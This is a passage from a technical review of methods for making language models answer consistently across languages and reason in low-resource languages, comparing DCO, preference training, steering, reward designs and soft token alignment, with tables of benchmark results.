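The model learns to answer Ottawa because it gave Ottawa a higher probability in English than it gave Toronto in Chinese. DCO uses no other information about which answer is right. If the Chinese probabilities had been 5% for Ottawa, 90% for Toronto and 5% for Montreal, the model would learn to answer Toronto in both languages, with a probability of 67%.

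These targets are the exact solution to a trade-off between agreeing with the other language and staying close to the original model. For language 1, the cost to minimise is

KL(π₁ ‖ p₁) − β₁ × Σ π₁(y) log p₂(y)

where π₁(y) is the new probability of answer y. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The second rewards answers that the original model considers likely in language 2. Minimising this cost directly would mean generating new answers throughout training. DCO avoids this by calculating the targets from the original model and minimising

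Σ |z₁(y) − log p₁(y) − β₁ log p₂(y)| + Σ |z₂(y) − log p₂(y) − β₂ log p₁(y)|

where z is the score that the model in training gives an answer before it converts scores into probabilities.

The two strengths should multiply to 1. The target scores in language 2 are then exactly β₂ times those in language 1, so the answers have the same order in both languages even if the model is more confident in one of them. Unequal strengths can protect the better language. The researchers tried this with English and Swahili on MMMLU, a set of academic questions with four options that human translators put into 14 languages:

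| English strength | Swahili strength | Change in RankC | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +9.8 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | +10.1 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | +7.2 | about 0 | +4.2 |

RankC measures how similarly a model ranks candidate answers in two languages. The setting that raised RankC the most was also the most harmful, because it made the English answers more like the poor Swahili ones. A developer who chose the strengths by consistency alone would have picked that setting.

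Training for consistency often raises accuracy even when the model isn't given the correct answers, because models' answers tend to be more uncertain when they are wrong. On MMMLU, the entropy of Qwen2.5 14B's answers, a measure of uncertainty, averaged 0.98 when they were wrong and 0.41 when they were right. So if the model answers confidently and correctly in one language, that answer usually outweighs an uncertain wrong one in another.

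### Preferring the English answer or the majority's

Several other methods use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred (w) and one rejected (l). For each pair, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(w)/ρ(w)) − log(π(l)/ρ(l)) ] )

where π is an answer's probability in the model being trained, ρ is its probability in the original model, β sets the strength of the training and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Unlike DCO, the method needs a rule for choosing the preferred answer.

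She, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *MAPO*, used models' English solutions as the standard for their solutions in other languages. The models solved the same mathematics problem several times in English and in another language. A separate translation model then calculated how probable the English solution was as a translation of each non-English one, and the solutions with higher scores were treated as preferred. The method didn't require checking whether any solution was correct, so it could also prefer solutions that repeated a mistake in the English reasoning.

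MAPO raised the average accuracy of MathOctopus 7B, a mathematics model based on Llama 2, from 41.2% to 57.4% on one test in ten languages. On MGSM, the average rose only from 39.5% to 41.6%, and English accuracy fell from 52.0% to 45.6%. Two stronger 7B models improved on MGSM in English as well, although the preference pairs contained no English solutions.

A model may know some facts better in another language than in English, so *CALM* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from all the languages to choose the preferred one. The model answers a multiple-choice question several times in each language, giving its reasoning each time, and the most common choice becomes the preferred answer. Every response that disagrees with it becomes a rejected answer, paired with a response that made the most common choice, translated into the same language.

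CALM raised the share of matching answers to commonsense questions from 57.7% to 61.1% in Llama 3 8B and from 50.5% to 57.3% in Mistral 7B when voting used English, Chinese and French. The majority answer was correct only slightly more often than the answer in the best single language. Adding languages in which the model mostly guesses could remove that advantage.

### Mapping representations onto English

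INCLINE leaves the model's parameters unchanged and intervenes while it processes a question. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, took 500 sentences in a language such as Portuguese, together with their English translations, and recorded the model's representation of the last token of each. For every layer, they then calculated the matrix W that minimises

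Σ ‖W h_source − h_English‖²

where h_source and h_English are the two representations. When a user asks a question in Portuguese, the method replaces the representation of its last token with

h_source + α W h_source

The researchers chose α, a number between −1 and 1, separately for each language and task. INCLINE raised the average accuracy of BLOOMZ 7B, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, by 1.1 to 5.0 points on five tests.

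### Comparing the methods on the same models

The original experiments used different models, languages and tests. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Aya Expanse 8B, using the same three tests. The candidate answers are names and other words in BMLAMA, and option letters in MMMLU and the commonsense test XCSQA. In bilingual training, the model learned from English and one other language, while in joint training it learned from all of a test's languages at once.

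For the English-reference method, they simplified MAPO to suit short answers. When the model's answers in English and another language differed, the translated English answer became the preferred one. The table gives the lowest and highest change in RankC among the three models:

| Method | Training | BMLAMA | MMMLU | XCSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCO | Joint | +12.9 to +20.4 | +8.9 to +11.6 | +7.5 to +15.8 |
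| DCO | Bilingual | +11.2 to +15.8 | +7.3 to +12.1 | +6.2 to +10.2 |
| English reference | Joint | +2.1 to +21.0 | +0.2 to +5.3 | −1.4 to +0.9 |
| English reference | Bilingual | +1.3 to +17.7 | −7.9 to +5.3 | −7.2 to +0.8 |
| CALM | Joint | +0.2 to +2.3 | +1.1 to +2.4 | +0.1 to +0.6 |
| INCLINE | Bilingual | −15.7 to −0.7 | −0.1 to +0.1 | −0.3 to +0.1 |

DCO improved consistency in every setting, most of all for Gemma 3 4B on BMLAMA, where it rose 20.4 points. CALM also improved consistency in every setting, but only slightly. English-reference training had mixed results. For Qwen2.5 7B, it raised consistency on BMLAMA by 21.0 points, more than DCO did, but bilingual training lowered consistency on MMMLU by 7.9 points and accuracy by 11.3 points.

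Qi and colleagues suggest that English answers are useful guides when they are names, but not when they are letters. Unlike "Ottawa", "B" means something different in each question, so training a model to prefer B over C might change how likely it is to choose those letters in general. DCO uses the probabilities of all the options, which may be why it had fewer problems with letters.

CALM's votes were unreliable. With 14 to 17 languages, only 39% to 60% of the answers chosen as preferred were correct. The lowest figure was for Gemma on BMLAMA.

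The comparison favours DCO in one respect, because DCO trains exactly what RankC measures. Three of the five researchers who made the comparison had helped to develop DCO. Von Rad and colleagues independently tested DCO on their own set of multiple-choice factual questions in 12 languages. It again gave the largest consistency gains of the methods they tried, raising RankC by 5.9 points in both OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

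### Agreement on wrong answers

Joint DCO training raised Gemma's consistency on MMMLU from 65.3 to 76.9, but its accuracy only from 49.1% to 49.9%. Most of the extra agreement must therefore have been on wrong answers or on how the less likely options were ranked.

The results from von Rad and colleagues show the same problem more directly, because they counted separately the facts that a model got right in all 12 languages and those for which it gave the same wrong answer in all 12:

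| Model | Right in all 12 before (%) | After DCO (%) | Same wrong answer in all 12 before (%) | After DCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.7 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

DCO did more good than harm in both models. But a mistake is harder to notice when a model repeats it across languages, because a bilingual user who asks again in another language may take the same wrong answer as confirmation.

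Developers who have correct answers can use them to reduce this risk. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* applied DPO, with correct answers as the preferred ones, and then DCO. This order gave the highest consistency in joint training on MMMLU, with accuracy close to that of DPO alone.

### Weak transfer between formats

Consistency training carries over well to new subjects if the questions have the same format. In one experiment, training Qwen2.5 14B with DCO on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics raised its consistency by 10 to 11 points on anatomy, medical genetics and two levels of mathematics. In college mathematics, average accuracy in languages other than English also rose from 37.5% to 49.9%.

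The gains carry over much less well to a different question format. When Qi and colleagues trained their three models on BMLAMA and tested them on MMMLU, neither DCO nor English-reference training made much difference. DCO training on XCSQA, which uses option letters as MMMLU does, raised consistency on MMMLU by 4.0 to 7.2 points. The models may partly have learned to rank the letters in the same order in every language, which would help with any multiple-choice test but not with questions that have no options.

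People rarely give a chatbot a list of options, so it matters whether the training also improves answers in the model's own words. Von Rad and colleagues tested this for DCO, CM-Align (another English-reference method), and a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) that rewards the model for answers it writes itself. In this version of GRPO, the model answers each question in all 12 languages. It gets one point for each correct answer, loses half a point for each answer that is not among the options, and gets a bonus point if all 12 are correct.

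All the training questions were multiple choice. The free-form test had no options, and the figures here are for seven languages used in training:

| Method | OLMo 2 7B: RankC | OLMo 2 7B: free-form accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B: RankC | Qwen2.5 7B: free-form accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.3 | 24.6 | 62.4 | 47.7 |
| DCO | +5.9 | +6.3 | +5.9 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +1.6 | +11.8 | +1.1 | +5.6 |
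| GRPO | −0.1 | +8.4 | +1.6 | +9.4 |

DCO had the best consistency scores but helped least with free-form answers in both models. von Rad and colleagues suggest that it mainly moves probability between answers the model can already reach, so it helps little when the model isn't shown the answer first. Using English as the reference language worked better for the English-dominant OLMo, while the method without a reference language worked better for the multilingual Qwen. Because only two models were tested, it is only a reasonable guess that others would follow this pattern. The free-form test measured accuracy, not how often the answers agreed across languages.

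Models can also be trained directly for consistency on written answers. DCO's developers minimised their original cost function while Qwen2.5 7B wrote full solutions to mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Of the problems it solved in at least one language, the share it solved in both rose from 84.7% to 86.9%. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) also used reinforcement learning to reward agreement, without favouring any language. Accuracy on MGSM rose most in the weaker languages, and the gains were smaller on tests from other fields.

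### Changing the answer without retraining

Other interventions of this kind may work even though INCLINE failed in the comparison. Qi and colleagues note that the method is sensitive to its settings and to the sentences used to calculate the matrices, and they tested newer models than BLOOMZ. But a method that needs careful tuning for every language and task is less practical than you would expect from how little computing it needs.

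INCLINE's worst result shows that a consistency score can be misleading. After INCLINE's matrices were fitted to BMLAMA, Aya's consistency on MMMLU rose by 26.5 points, but its accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about the 25% expected from guessing. The model was choosing nearly the same letter for every question.

Other studies add a fixed vector to the model's representations instead of transforming them with a matrix. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) adds one vector to strengthen recall of a fact and another to strengthen its translation into the answer's language. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) calculates a vector from the difference between representations in English and another language. Adding this vector improved accuracy for three models across three datasets and 19 languages when the prompt included worked examples, although some vectors failed when applied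 to a different task.

Steering can also damage answers that were fine before. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* tests whether steering can make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions had more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of someone with two passports. The distance between the English answers and those in the other language ranges from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for no overlap. In one setting, steering reduced the distance for German from 0.52 to 0.44. But one steering vector for Bulgarian made the answers worse for 182 ordinary subjects and better for only 36.

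Telling the model to answer from the perspective of a German speaker reduced the distance further, to 0.40, and hardly affected its answers about ordinary facts. On separate questions about everyday customs, this kind of prompt raised the share of answers typical of the target culture from 33% to 86%, while steering left it at 33%. That test rather favors prompting, because the instruction nearly gives away which option to choose. Still, the result shows that the model already had much of the relevant knowledge but did not use it by default.

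#### Searching for a fact in several languages

Prompts can also send a model looking for a fact in another language. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, asked models to translate a question, answer it in another language and translate the answer back. These are average accuracies on general facts in 13 languages:

| Instruction | Accuracy (%) |
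|---|---|
| Answer directly | 54.6 |
| Reason in the language of the question | 62.1 |
| Reason in the language of the question 13 times, then vote | 61.2 |
| Reason in English | 66.2 |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | 70.4 |
| Do the same 13 times, then vote | 75.0 |

Changing the language helped more than using extra computation in the original language. Letting the model choose the language also worked better than always using English, which suggests that the model could recall some facts more easily in other languages. In the last row, at least one of the 13 attempts was correct for 85.7% of the questions, so voting often failed to select the correct answer.

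Consistency also improved, by more than the gain in accuracy explains. Diskind and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither was correct, and calculated how much agreement the gain in accuracy alone would produce. Asking questions in 13 languages and combining the answers produced about 6 points more agreement than that.

These gains probably don't carry over fully to smaller models. The tests used Gemini, GPT-4o, Grok and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model that translates poorly could lose the meaning of the question, and it stores fewer facts in any language. Thirteen attempts per question would also cancel much of the saving from using a small model.

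### Code-switching and word alignment

In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) studied training that links individual words across languages. They took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of …", replaced the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A model that connects the Arabic name for Paris with the English one should still predict "France".

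Code-switching in the training text made the predictions clearly more consistent, especially for languages with non-Latin scripts. Word alignment, in which the model learns to match words with their translations in parallel sentences, did the same. Both reduced a loss of consistency that otherwise began in the middle layers, and word alignment reduced it more. Ordinary instruction training had little effect, and it made Llama 3.1 8B no more consistent.

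This seems to contradict the controlled pretraining experiments by Gaber and colleagues, where code-switching and activation alignment barely helped models transfer facts between English and Arabic. Ai and colleagues, however, tested both methods on versions of XLM-R, which fills in missing words, and asked about well-known facts that the model could have read in many languages. Gaber and colleagues tested whether a model could use an invented fact that it had read in only one language. Linking the names for Paris may be enough for a model to retrieve a fact it already connects with the city, but not to use a new fact in another language.

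The test used by Ai and colleagues also resembles code-switched training text, which could favour models trained on such text, although they report that their findings hold for fully translated statements too. They did not try either method on a model that writes answers, so the methods' value for today's smaller chat models is unproven.

They also tried to improve consistency without training the model, by copying some of its internal activity while processing the English statement into its processing of the mixed-language one. This worked in the larger versions of two older kinds of model. Among the Llama models, it worked for the 1-billion-parameter model but not the 8-billion-parameter one.

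### Questions whose answers should differ

Some questions, such as which number to call in an emergency or whether to leave a tip, have different right answers in different places. A model trained too strongly for consistency might give the American answer to everyone.

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, found signs of this in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. They compared four alignment methods in six languages, using academic questions with the same right answer everywhere and questions about everyday life from the BLEND test. They removed country names from the BLEND questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language.

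All four methods improved the academic scores on average and lowered the cultural ones. Aligning the middle layers raised academic scores the most, by 2.3 points. A preference method that teaches the model to answer in the language of the question raised academic scores by 1.9 points but lowered cultural scores by 3.4, the largest drop. Training on translated instructions raised academic scores by only 0.9 points and lowered cultural scores the least.

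The training material may have caused part of the damage. The three methods that changed the model's parameters all used English conversations translated into the other languages, so they trained the model to give answers written for English speakers. The scoring is also somewhat arbitrary, because only Spain's answers counted for Spanish and a reply suited to Mexico would have been marked wrong.

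Han and colleagues also found that universal facts were easiest to influence in the middle layers and cultural knowledge in deeper ones. Steering the two sets of layers separately improved both scores for every method but did not fully remove the conflict between them.

Qi and colleagues saw less harm from DCO. They trained their models on questions with the same answer everywhere and tested them on GEOMLAMA, a set of 125 questions about places and customs. Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, with the largest drop being 2.6 points. On the 100 questions whose answers differ between English and Chinese, DCO raised Qwen's accuracy in Chinese from 56.0% to 56.5%.

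They suggest that models already process cultural questions differently, because a simple classifier could use the model's representations to tell these questions from the others. But the classifier could also do this from the wording alone, so the model may just be responding to different topics. Another explanation is weak transfer, since training that barely affects factual questions in a new format is unlikely to do much damage to cultural ones.

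The results for free-form answers were more concerning. On BLEND, DCO changed average accuracy in languages other than English by between −4.3 and +0.7 points. The largest drop came after Gemma 3 4B was trained on XCSQA. Its accuracy fell from 48.6% to 44.3% in those languages, but by only 0.9 points in English. By one of the two measures of similarity, its answers had also become more alike across languages than those of any other model tested. When the right answer depends on where people live, greater agreement can therefore mean that the model has stopped giving them the answer that applies there.

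## Improving reasoning in languages with little training data

A model can answer a Swahili question by reasoning in Swahili or in English. Many models do better in English because most of the reasoning examples they learned from were in English. *MET* (2026) reports that forcing Qwen3 4B to reason in the question's language lowered its moral reasoning score by about 2 points on average. But someone who doesn't read English can't check English reasoning for a misread number or a wrong assumption.

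Reasoning in another language can also cost more, because it often takes more tokens. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) tested models in 43 languages and found that one Claude model cost 2.22 times as much to run in Thai as in English, while its accuracy was 5.1 points lower.

### Qwen3 at each stage of post-training

Li, Li and colleagues (*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, 2026) tested Qwen3 4B at several stages of further training. They gave each version 70 competition mathematics problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, told it to reason in the language of the problem, and collected 16 solutions to each problem.

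A solution counts as usable here if the answer is correct, the trace is in the requested language, and the model finishes. A response is unfinished if it reaches the limit of 24,576 tokens or gets stuck repeating itself. These are the averages for the five languages other than English:

| Version of Qwen3 4B | Correct (%) | In the requested language (%) | Unfinished (%) | Usable (%) | Problems with a usable solution in 16 attempts (%) |
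|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2 | 39.8 | 4.7 | 28.6 | 35.7 |
| After multilingual fine-tuning | 61.4 | 99.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 84.6 |
| Then rewarded for correctness only | 60.5 | 8.7 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 15.4 |
| Then rewarded for correctness and language | 60.1 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 60.0 | 81.7 |

The released model reasoned in Chinese and Russian when asked to, but almost never in Spanish, French or Arabic. It still solved more than 91% of the problems in each of those three languages within 16 attempts, nearly always by reasoning in English. Spanish has almost as many pages in Common Crawl as Chinese, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the difference between them, and post-training is a more likely cause.

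The released model had both weaknesses in Swahili. It solved only 54.3% of the problems within 16 attempts, and never by reasoning in Swahili. Li and colleagues left Swahili out of the later stages, so their results show how to change a model's reasoning language more than how to help it in a low-resource language.

When given a problem in English and told to reason in Chinese, Spanish, French or Arabic, the released model never did so.

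#### Fine-tuning on translated solutions

The researchers started with about 45,000 English solutions to mathematics problems, divided them among the six languages, and had Qwen3 14B translate those not assigned to English. They then trained Qwen3 4B on the 43,218 solutions that passed their checks.

All of the increase in problems with a usable solution came from Spanish, French and Arabic. The share of such problems fell from 91.4% to 85.7% in Chinese and from 85.7% to 82.9% in Russian, where the released model already used the right language.

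Mixing languages was probably not the main reason for the lower accuracy. Accuracy in English fell by 8.8 points after multilingual fine-tuning and by 9.2 after fine-tuning on English solutions alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the new examples overwrote part of Qwen's earlier mathematical training. In Arabic, however, accuracy fell by 22.1 points after multilingual fine-tuning and by only 10.7 after English-only fine-tuning. Much of this difference is probably due to unfinished responses, which became 27.9 points more common in Arabic after multilingual fine-tuning.

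In one problem, a woman fills three glasses with juice and a fourth only one-third full. The task is to find how much she must pour from each full glass to make all four equal. The total is 10/3 glasses, so each should hold 5/6, and she must pour 1/6 of a glass from each full one. In Arabic, the fine-tuned model set up the problem correctly, then repeated one sentence 442 times and never answered. In French, it reached the right answer but repeated itself so much that the response counted as unfinished. The unfinished responses therefore include some correct answers.

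Qwen3 8B followed the same pattern. Problems with a usable solution rose from 30.6% to 86.3%, and unfinished responses from 5.8% to 18.2%.

#### Three ways to reward a solution

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Li and colleagues used three rewards:

correctness only: R = C

added language bonus: R = 0.7C + 0.3ℓ

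conditional language bonus: R = C × (0.7 + 0.3ℓ)

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. ℓ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the trace is in the requested language. For a problem in Arabic, the rewards are:

| Solution | Correctness only | Added bonus | Conditional bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in Arabic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, in English | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, in Arabic | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
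| Wrong, in English | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the added bonus, a wrong answer still earns 0.3 for being in Arabic. Wrong solutions received between 44% and 82% of the total reward during most of this phase. After 200 training steps, the researchers switched to the conditional bonus, which gives wrong answers nothing.

A separate model rewarded only for correctness went back to English, using the requested language in 8.7% of its reasoning traces. Its traces in other languages had often got stuck in loops, so English ones may have earned more reward at first.

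*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) found the same drift towards the language that dominates pretraining. A reward for using the requested language reduced the drift but also lowered performance. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) also found that forcing models to keep to one language greatly reduced accuracy. Li and colleagues found almost no loss (60.1% compared with 60.5%), perhaps because their model had already been trained to reason in all six languages. But they trained each version only once and tested it on 70 problems, so they could have missed a small loss.

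The results also don't prove that the conditional bonus was necessary. The model had a usable solution to 83.4% of the problems at the end of the added-bonus phase, slightly more than after the switch. The argument for the conditional bonus is that wrong answers had been receiving rewards, which could do more damage in longer training.

Reinforcement learning also did not produce more usable solutions than fine-tuning had. It mostly turned unfinished responses into finished wrong ones, and wrong answers in the requested language rose from 18% to 39% of responses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a confident wrong answer may mislead people more than a response that obviously failed. The benefit was that usable solutions took fewer tokens. Per token generated, the model produced 87% as many usable solutions in the other languages as in English, up from 62% after fine-tuning.

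### Training on many languages together

Li and colleagues changed the reasoning language of a finished model. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, instead taught a model to reason in 45 languages from the start of its post-training. They used Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model that had already learned from text in more than 70 languages, and mixed three kinds of examples in every training batch:

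- About 2.2 million English problems with reasoning traces.
- Translations of such problems and traces into 44 other languages, with fewer than 5,000 examples in most of them.
- About 4.9 million ordinary instructions and answers in 67 languages, without reasoning traces.

They also trained a second version on the same problems with all the traces in English. For comparison, they made Qwen3.5 4B reason in the user's language by starting its trace with a phrase in that language. These are the average scores in languages other than English:

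| Test | Tiny Aya, English traces | Tiny Aya, user's language | Qwen3.5 4B, mostly English traces | Qwen3.5 4B, forced into user's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics | 18.6 | 11.1 | 39.8 | 27.6 |
| Open-ended writing | 85.3 | 85.8 | 79.9 | 67.7 |
| Following instructions | 52.8 | 50.7 | 23.8 | 33.8 |
| Physical common sense | 72.3 | 70.7 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| Cultural knowledge and reasoning | 42.6 | 39.8 | 37.0 | 37.7 |

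Tiny Aya used the user's language in at least 93.8% of its reasoning traces on every test and lost little accuracy except in harder mathematics. Qwen3.5 was still much better at mathematics, even when forced to reason in languages other than English. Mofakhami and colleagues attribute most of its lead to reinforcement learning, which Tiny Aya did not have.

In the table, Tiny Aya did slightly worse on both the culture-specific common-sense questions and the cultural questions when it reasoned in the user's language. These results do not support one argument for reasoning in that language, which is that a model may recall local knowledge more easily in it.

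The mixture helped most in languages with little text. In the 15 languages with the most web pages, forced Qwen3.5 averaged 61.5% and Tiny Aya 58.8%. In the 15 with the fewest, including Swahili, Yoruba and Khmer, Qwen3.5 trailed Tiny Aya by more than 25%, and its reasoning traces were much longer.

#### What each part of the mixture does

Smaller experiments with translated traces in up to ten languages tested the parts separately. Training on more languages made the model more likely to reason in languages for which it had no traces. On school mathematics, it did so 14% of the time after training on one language besides English, 35% after two, and 60% after ten. Accuracy hardly changed, so adding languages did not seem to lower performance in the others, as it can in pretraining. On the instruction test, the rate rose only from 10% to 16%.

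When the share of ordinary instructions in the mixture rose from zero to 10%, accuracy on school mathematics in languages without training traces rose from 49% to 67%, and the share of the model's traces written in the right language rose from 46% to 89%. The best proportion was about 20% to 30%. At around 40%, the model began to skip reasoning altogether.

More English traces improved mathematics in all languages but had little effect on writing. Combining separately trained single-language models gave good accuracy, but the combined model reasoned entirely in English. Training first on English and then on other languages produced more traces in the right language but lower accuracy.

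The model also depends on the instruction "Think in the same language as the prompt," which it learned during training. Without it, the model may go back to English. The translated traces probably also carry over English ways of explaining a problem, and Mofakhami and colleagues did not ask speakers of the languages to judge the traces.

### Rewarding the same answer in every language

Reinforcement learning can also use several languages. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 English mathematics problems, then repeated the training with Russian translations added. Average accuracy across 11 languages was 54.2% with English alone and 57.9% with both. In low-resource languages, it rose from 29.5% to 36.3%, although neither training run included problems in those languages.

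Training on 2,000 different English problems gave an average of 55.8%, so the gain did not come only from having more examples. Adding French as a third language raised the average only slightly further, to 58.4%.

This training requires correct answers. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* describes a method that needs only English questions:

1. The model translates 1,000 English mathematics questions into other languages.
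2. It answers each version 32 times, reasoning in the language of the question.
3. Each answer earns a reward based on how common it is across all the languages.
4. Training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

With L languages, the reward for an answer y is

R(y) = log q(y), where q(y) = [p₁(y) + … + p_L(y)] / L

and p is the share of the model's attempts in one language that gave that answer.

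Suppose a model solves the candle problem correctly (8 centimetres) in 90% of its English attempts and 30% of its Korean ones, and otherwise answers 480. Averaged over the two languages, the shares are 60% for 8 and 40% for 480. Each answer's reward is the log of its average share, which gives log 0.6 = −0.51 for 8 and log 0.4 = −0.92 for 480, so training favours the correct answer in both languages. But if the model also attempts the problem in Telugu and answers 8 only 20% of the time, the average for 8 falls to 47%, and training favours 480 in all three languages, including English.

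The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on MGSM, the set of school mathematics problems:

| Language | 1.5B before (%) | After (%) | 7B before (%) | After (%) | 14B before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.4 | 50.3 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 46.5 | 55.2 | 37.4 | 76.0 | 44.0 | 88.4 |
| Bengali | 12.0 | 21.2 | 30.0 | 54.8 | 37.6 | 65.6 |
| Telugu | 4.4 | 7.2 | 18.2 | 24.0 | 21.8 | 44.6 |
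| Swahili | 2.8 | 5.2 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 40.4 | 49.6 |
| Average of 11 languages | 33.1 | 40.9 | 44.2 | 59.3 | 55.2 | 76.9 |

The average gain grew with model size, from 7.8 points to 21.7. Performance in Swahili improved much less than in Russian, and in the 7B model it got slightly worse.

The Russian results are suspicious because the two larger models initially scored below the smallest one. The larger models were probably not worse at Russian mathematics, but may have written their answers in a form that the scoring program could not read. Peter and colleagues found this fault in the original test. Training used the same program to read answers, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected format. The 14B model improved by only 3.4 to 6.2 points on three other tests, one of them in science.

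Most of the improvement came from comparing answers across languages. When the 7B model was rewarded only for agreeing with itself within each language, its average rose by just 4.6 points. Using the English answers alone as the standard worked slightly better than combining the answers from all languages, and much better in Telugu (34.4% compared with 24.0%). This fits the candle example, where adding a weak language made the shared answer worse.

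DCO also trains for agreement, but it needs a fixed list of candidate answers, whereas here the model writes out its own solution. This method still needs final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it would be hard to use for open-ended advice.

### Soft token alignment

Self-consistency training compares only the final answers. He, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning*, also compare the reasoning that leads to them. Their method, SOLAR, uses "soft tokens", which are averages of several possible next tokens:

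soft token = p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + … + p₃₀E₃₀

Here, E is a token's embedding and p is its probability. The sum covers the 30 most likely tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model's next word is "half" with a probability of 60% or *nusu*, Swahili for "half", with a probability of 40%. If their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the soft token is

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.92, 0.24)

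An ordinary token would have to be one word or the other, while the soft token keeps some of both.

During fine-tuning, the model reads the same solved problem in English and Swahili. SOLAR calculates a soft token at each position in the solution and averages them to get one list of numbers per language, s. It then adds a penalty for differences between the two lists:

total error = prediction error + 0.5 × [1 − cos(s_Swahili, s_English)]

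where cos is the cosine similarity. The penalty changes only how the model processes Swahili, because the English list is a fixed target. After training, the model writes ordinary tokens again.

He and colleagues trained on 1,000 difficult problems with reasoning traces in ten languages. To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the examples, they also fine-tuned models on the same examples without it. These are the results on MGSM:

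| Language | 4B released (%) | 4B fine-tuned (%) | 4B with SOLAR (%) | 8B released (%) | 8B fine-tuned (%) | 8B with SOLAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.4 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| French | 81.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 91.3 |
| Thai | 83.4 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 89.4 | 91.2 | 92.8 |
| Telugu | 64.2 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 83.2 |
| Swahili | 29.0 | 47.2 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
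| Average of 7 languages | 74.0 | 76.3 | 78.3 | 83.4 | 86.9 | 88.3 |

Swahili improved by far the most, but mainly because of ordinary fine-tuning, which alone accounts for about three quarters of the 4B model's gain and over nine tenths of the 8B model's. AlignX, an earlier method that aligns representations in the middle layers, also brought the 4B model to 53.5% in Swahili, so soft tokens were not essential there. However, SOLAR's average was higher than AlignX's on all four of the study's tests.

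The study also reports better consistency, measured as the share of questions a model answers correctly in both English and another language. For the 4B model, this share rose from 69.3% to 75.6% on MGSM. But the measure follows accuracy so closely (a correlation of 0.996 across models and tests) that it adds almost no separate evidence of consistency.

Using English as the target mattered a good deal. Swahili accuracy was 40.6% with Chinese as the target and 36.8% with French, both lower than after fine-tuning without a penalty.

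He and colleagues also trained Qwen3 4B to answer the same non-English questions with English reasoning traces. Its Swahili accuracy fell to 26.2%, slightly below the released model's. This seems to conflict with the good results that Lasbordes and colleagues got by training an 8B model to reason in English about Swahili problems. The models differed in size, and the tests used different versions of the problems. English reasoning may therefore work well for Swahili questions only if the model also learns to read the questions reliably.

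### Adding language ability or drawing it out

Self-consistency training can only draw out ability that a model already has, because the model produces all the translations and answers. A model that reads Swahili poorly gets no better Swahili to learn from. This would explain why Qwen2.5 7B made no progress in Swahili while the 14B version, which started at 40.4%, did. Rewards for correctness and language also only select among solutions the model can write. These rewards can still help when a model knows a language but doesn't reason in it, as was the case with Qwen3 and Spanish.

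Translated traces and ordinary instructions can add ability because they contain text that the model could not have written itself. The clearest evidence is Tiny Aya's 18-point gain in mathematics after training on ordinary instructions in languages for which it had no traces. This evidence is uncertain because Tiny Aya's pretraining data included those languages, so the model may have learned to use them better rather than gained new ability. Testing its reading comprehension before and after the training would help to distinguish these explanations. The penalty in soft token alignment adds no Swahili text to the fine-tuning examples, so the 4B model's extra 6.3 points came from better use of the same material.

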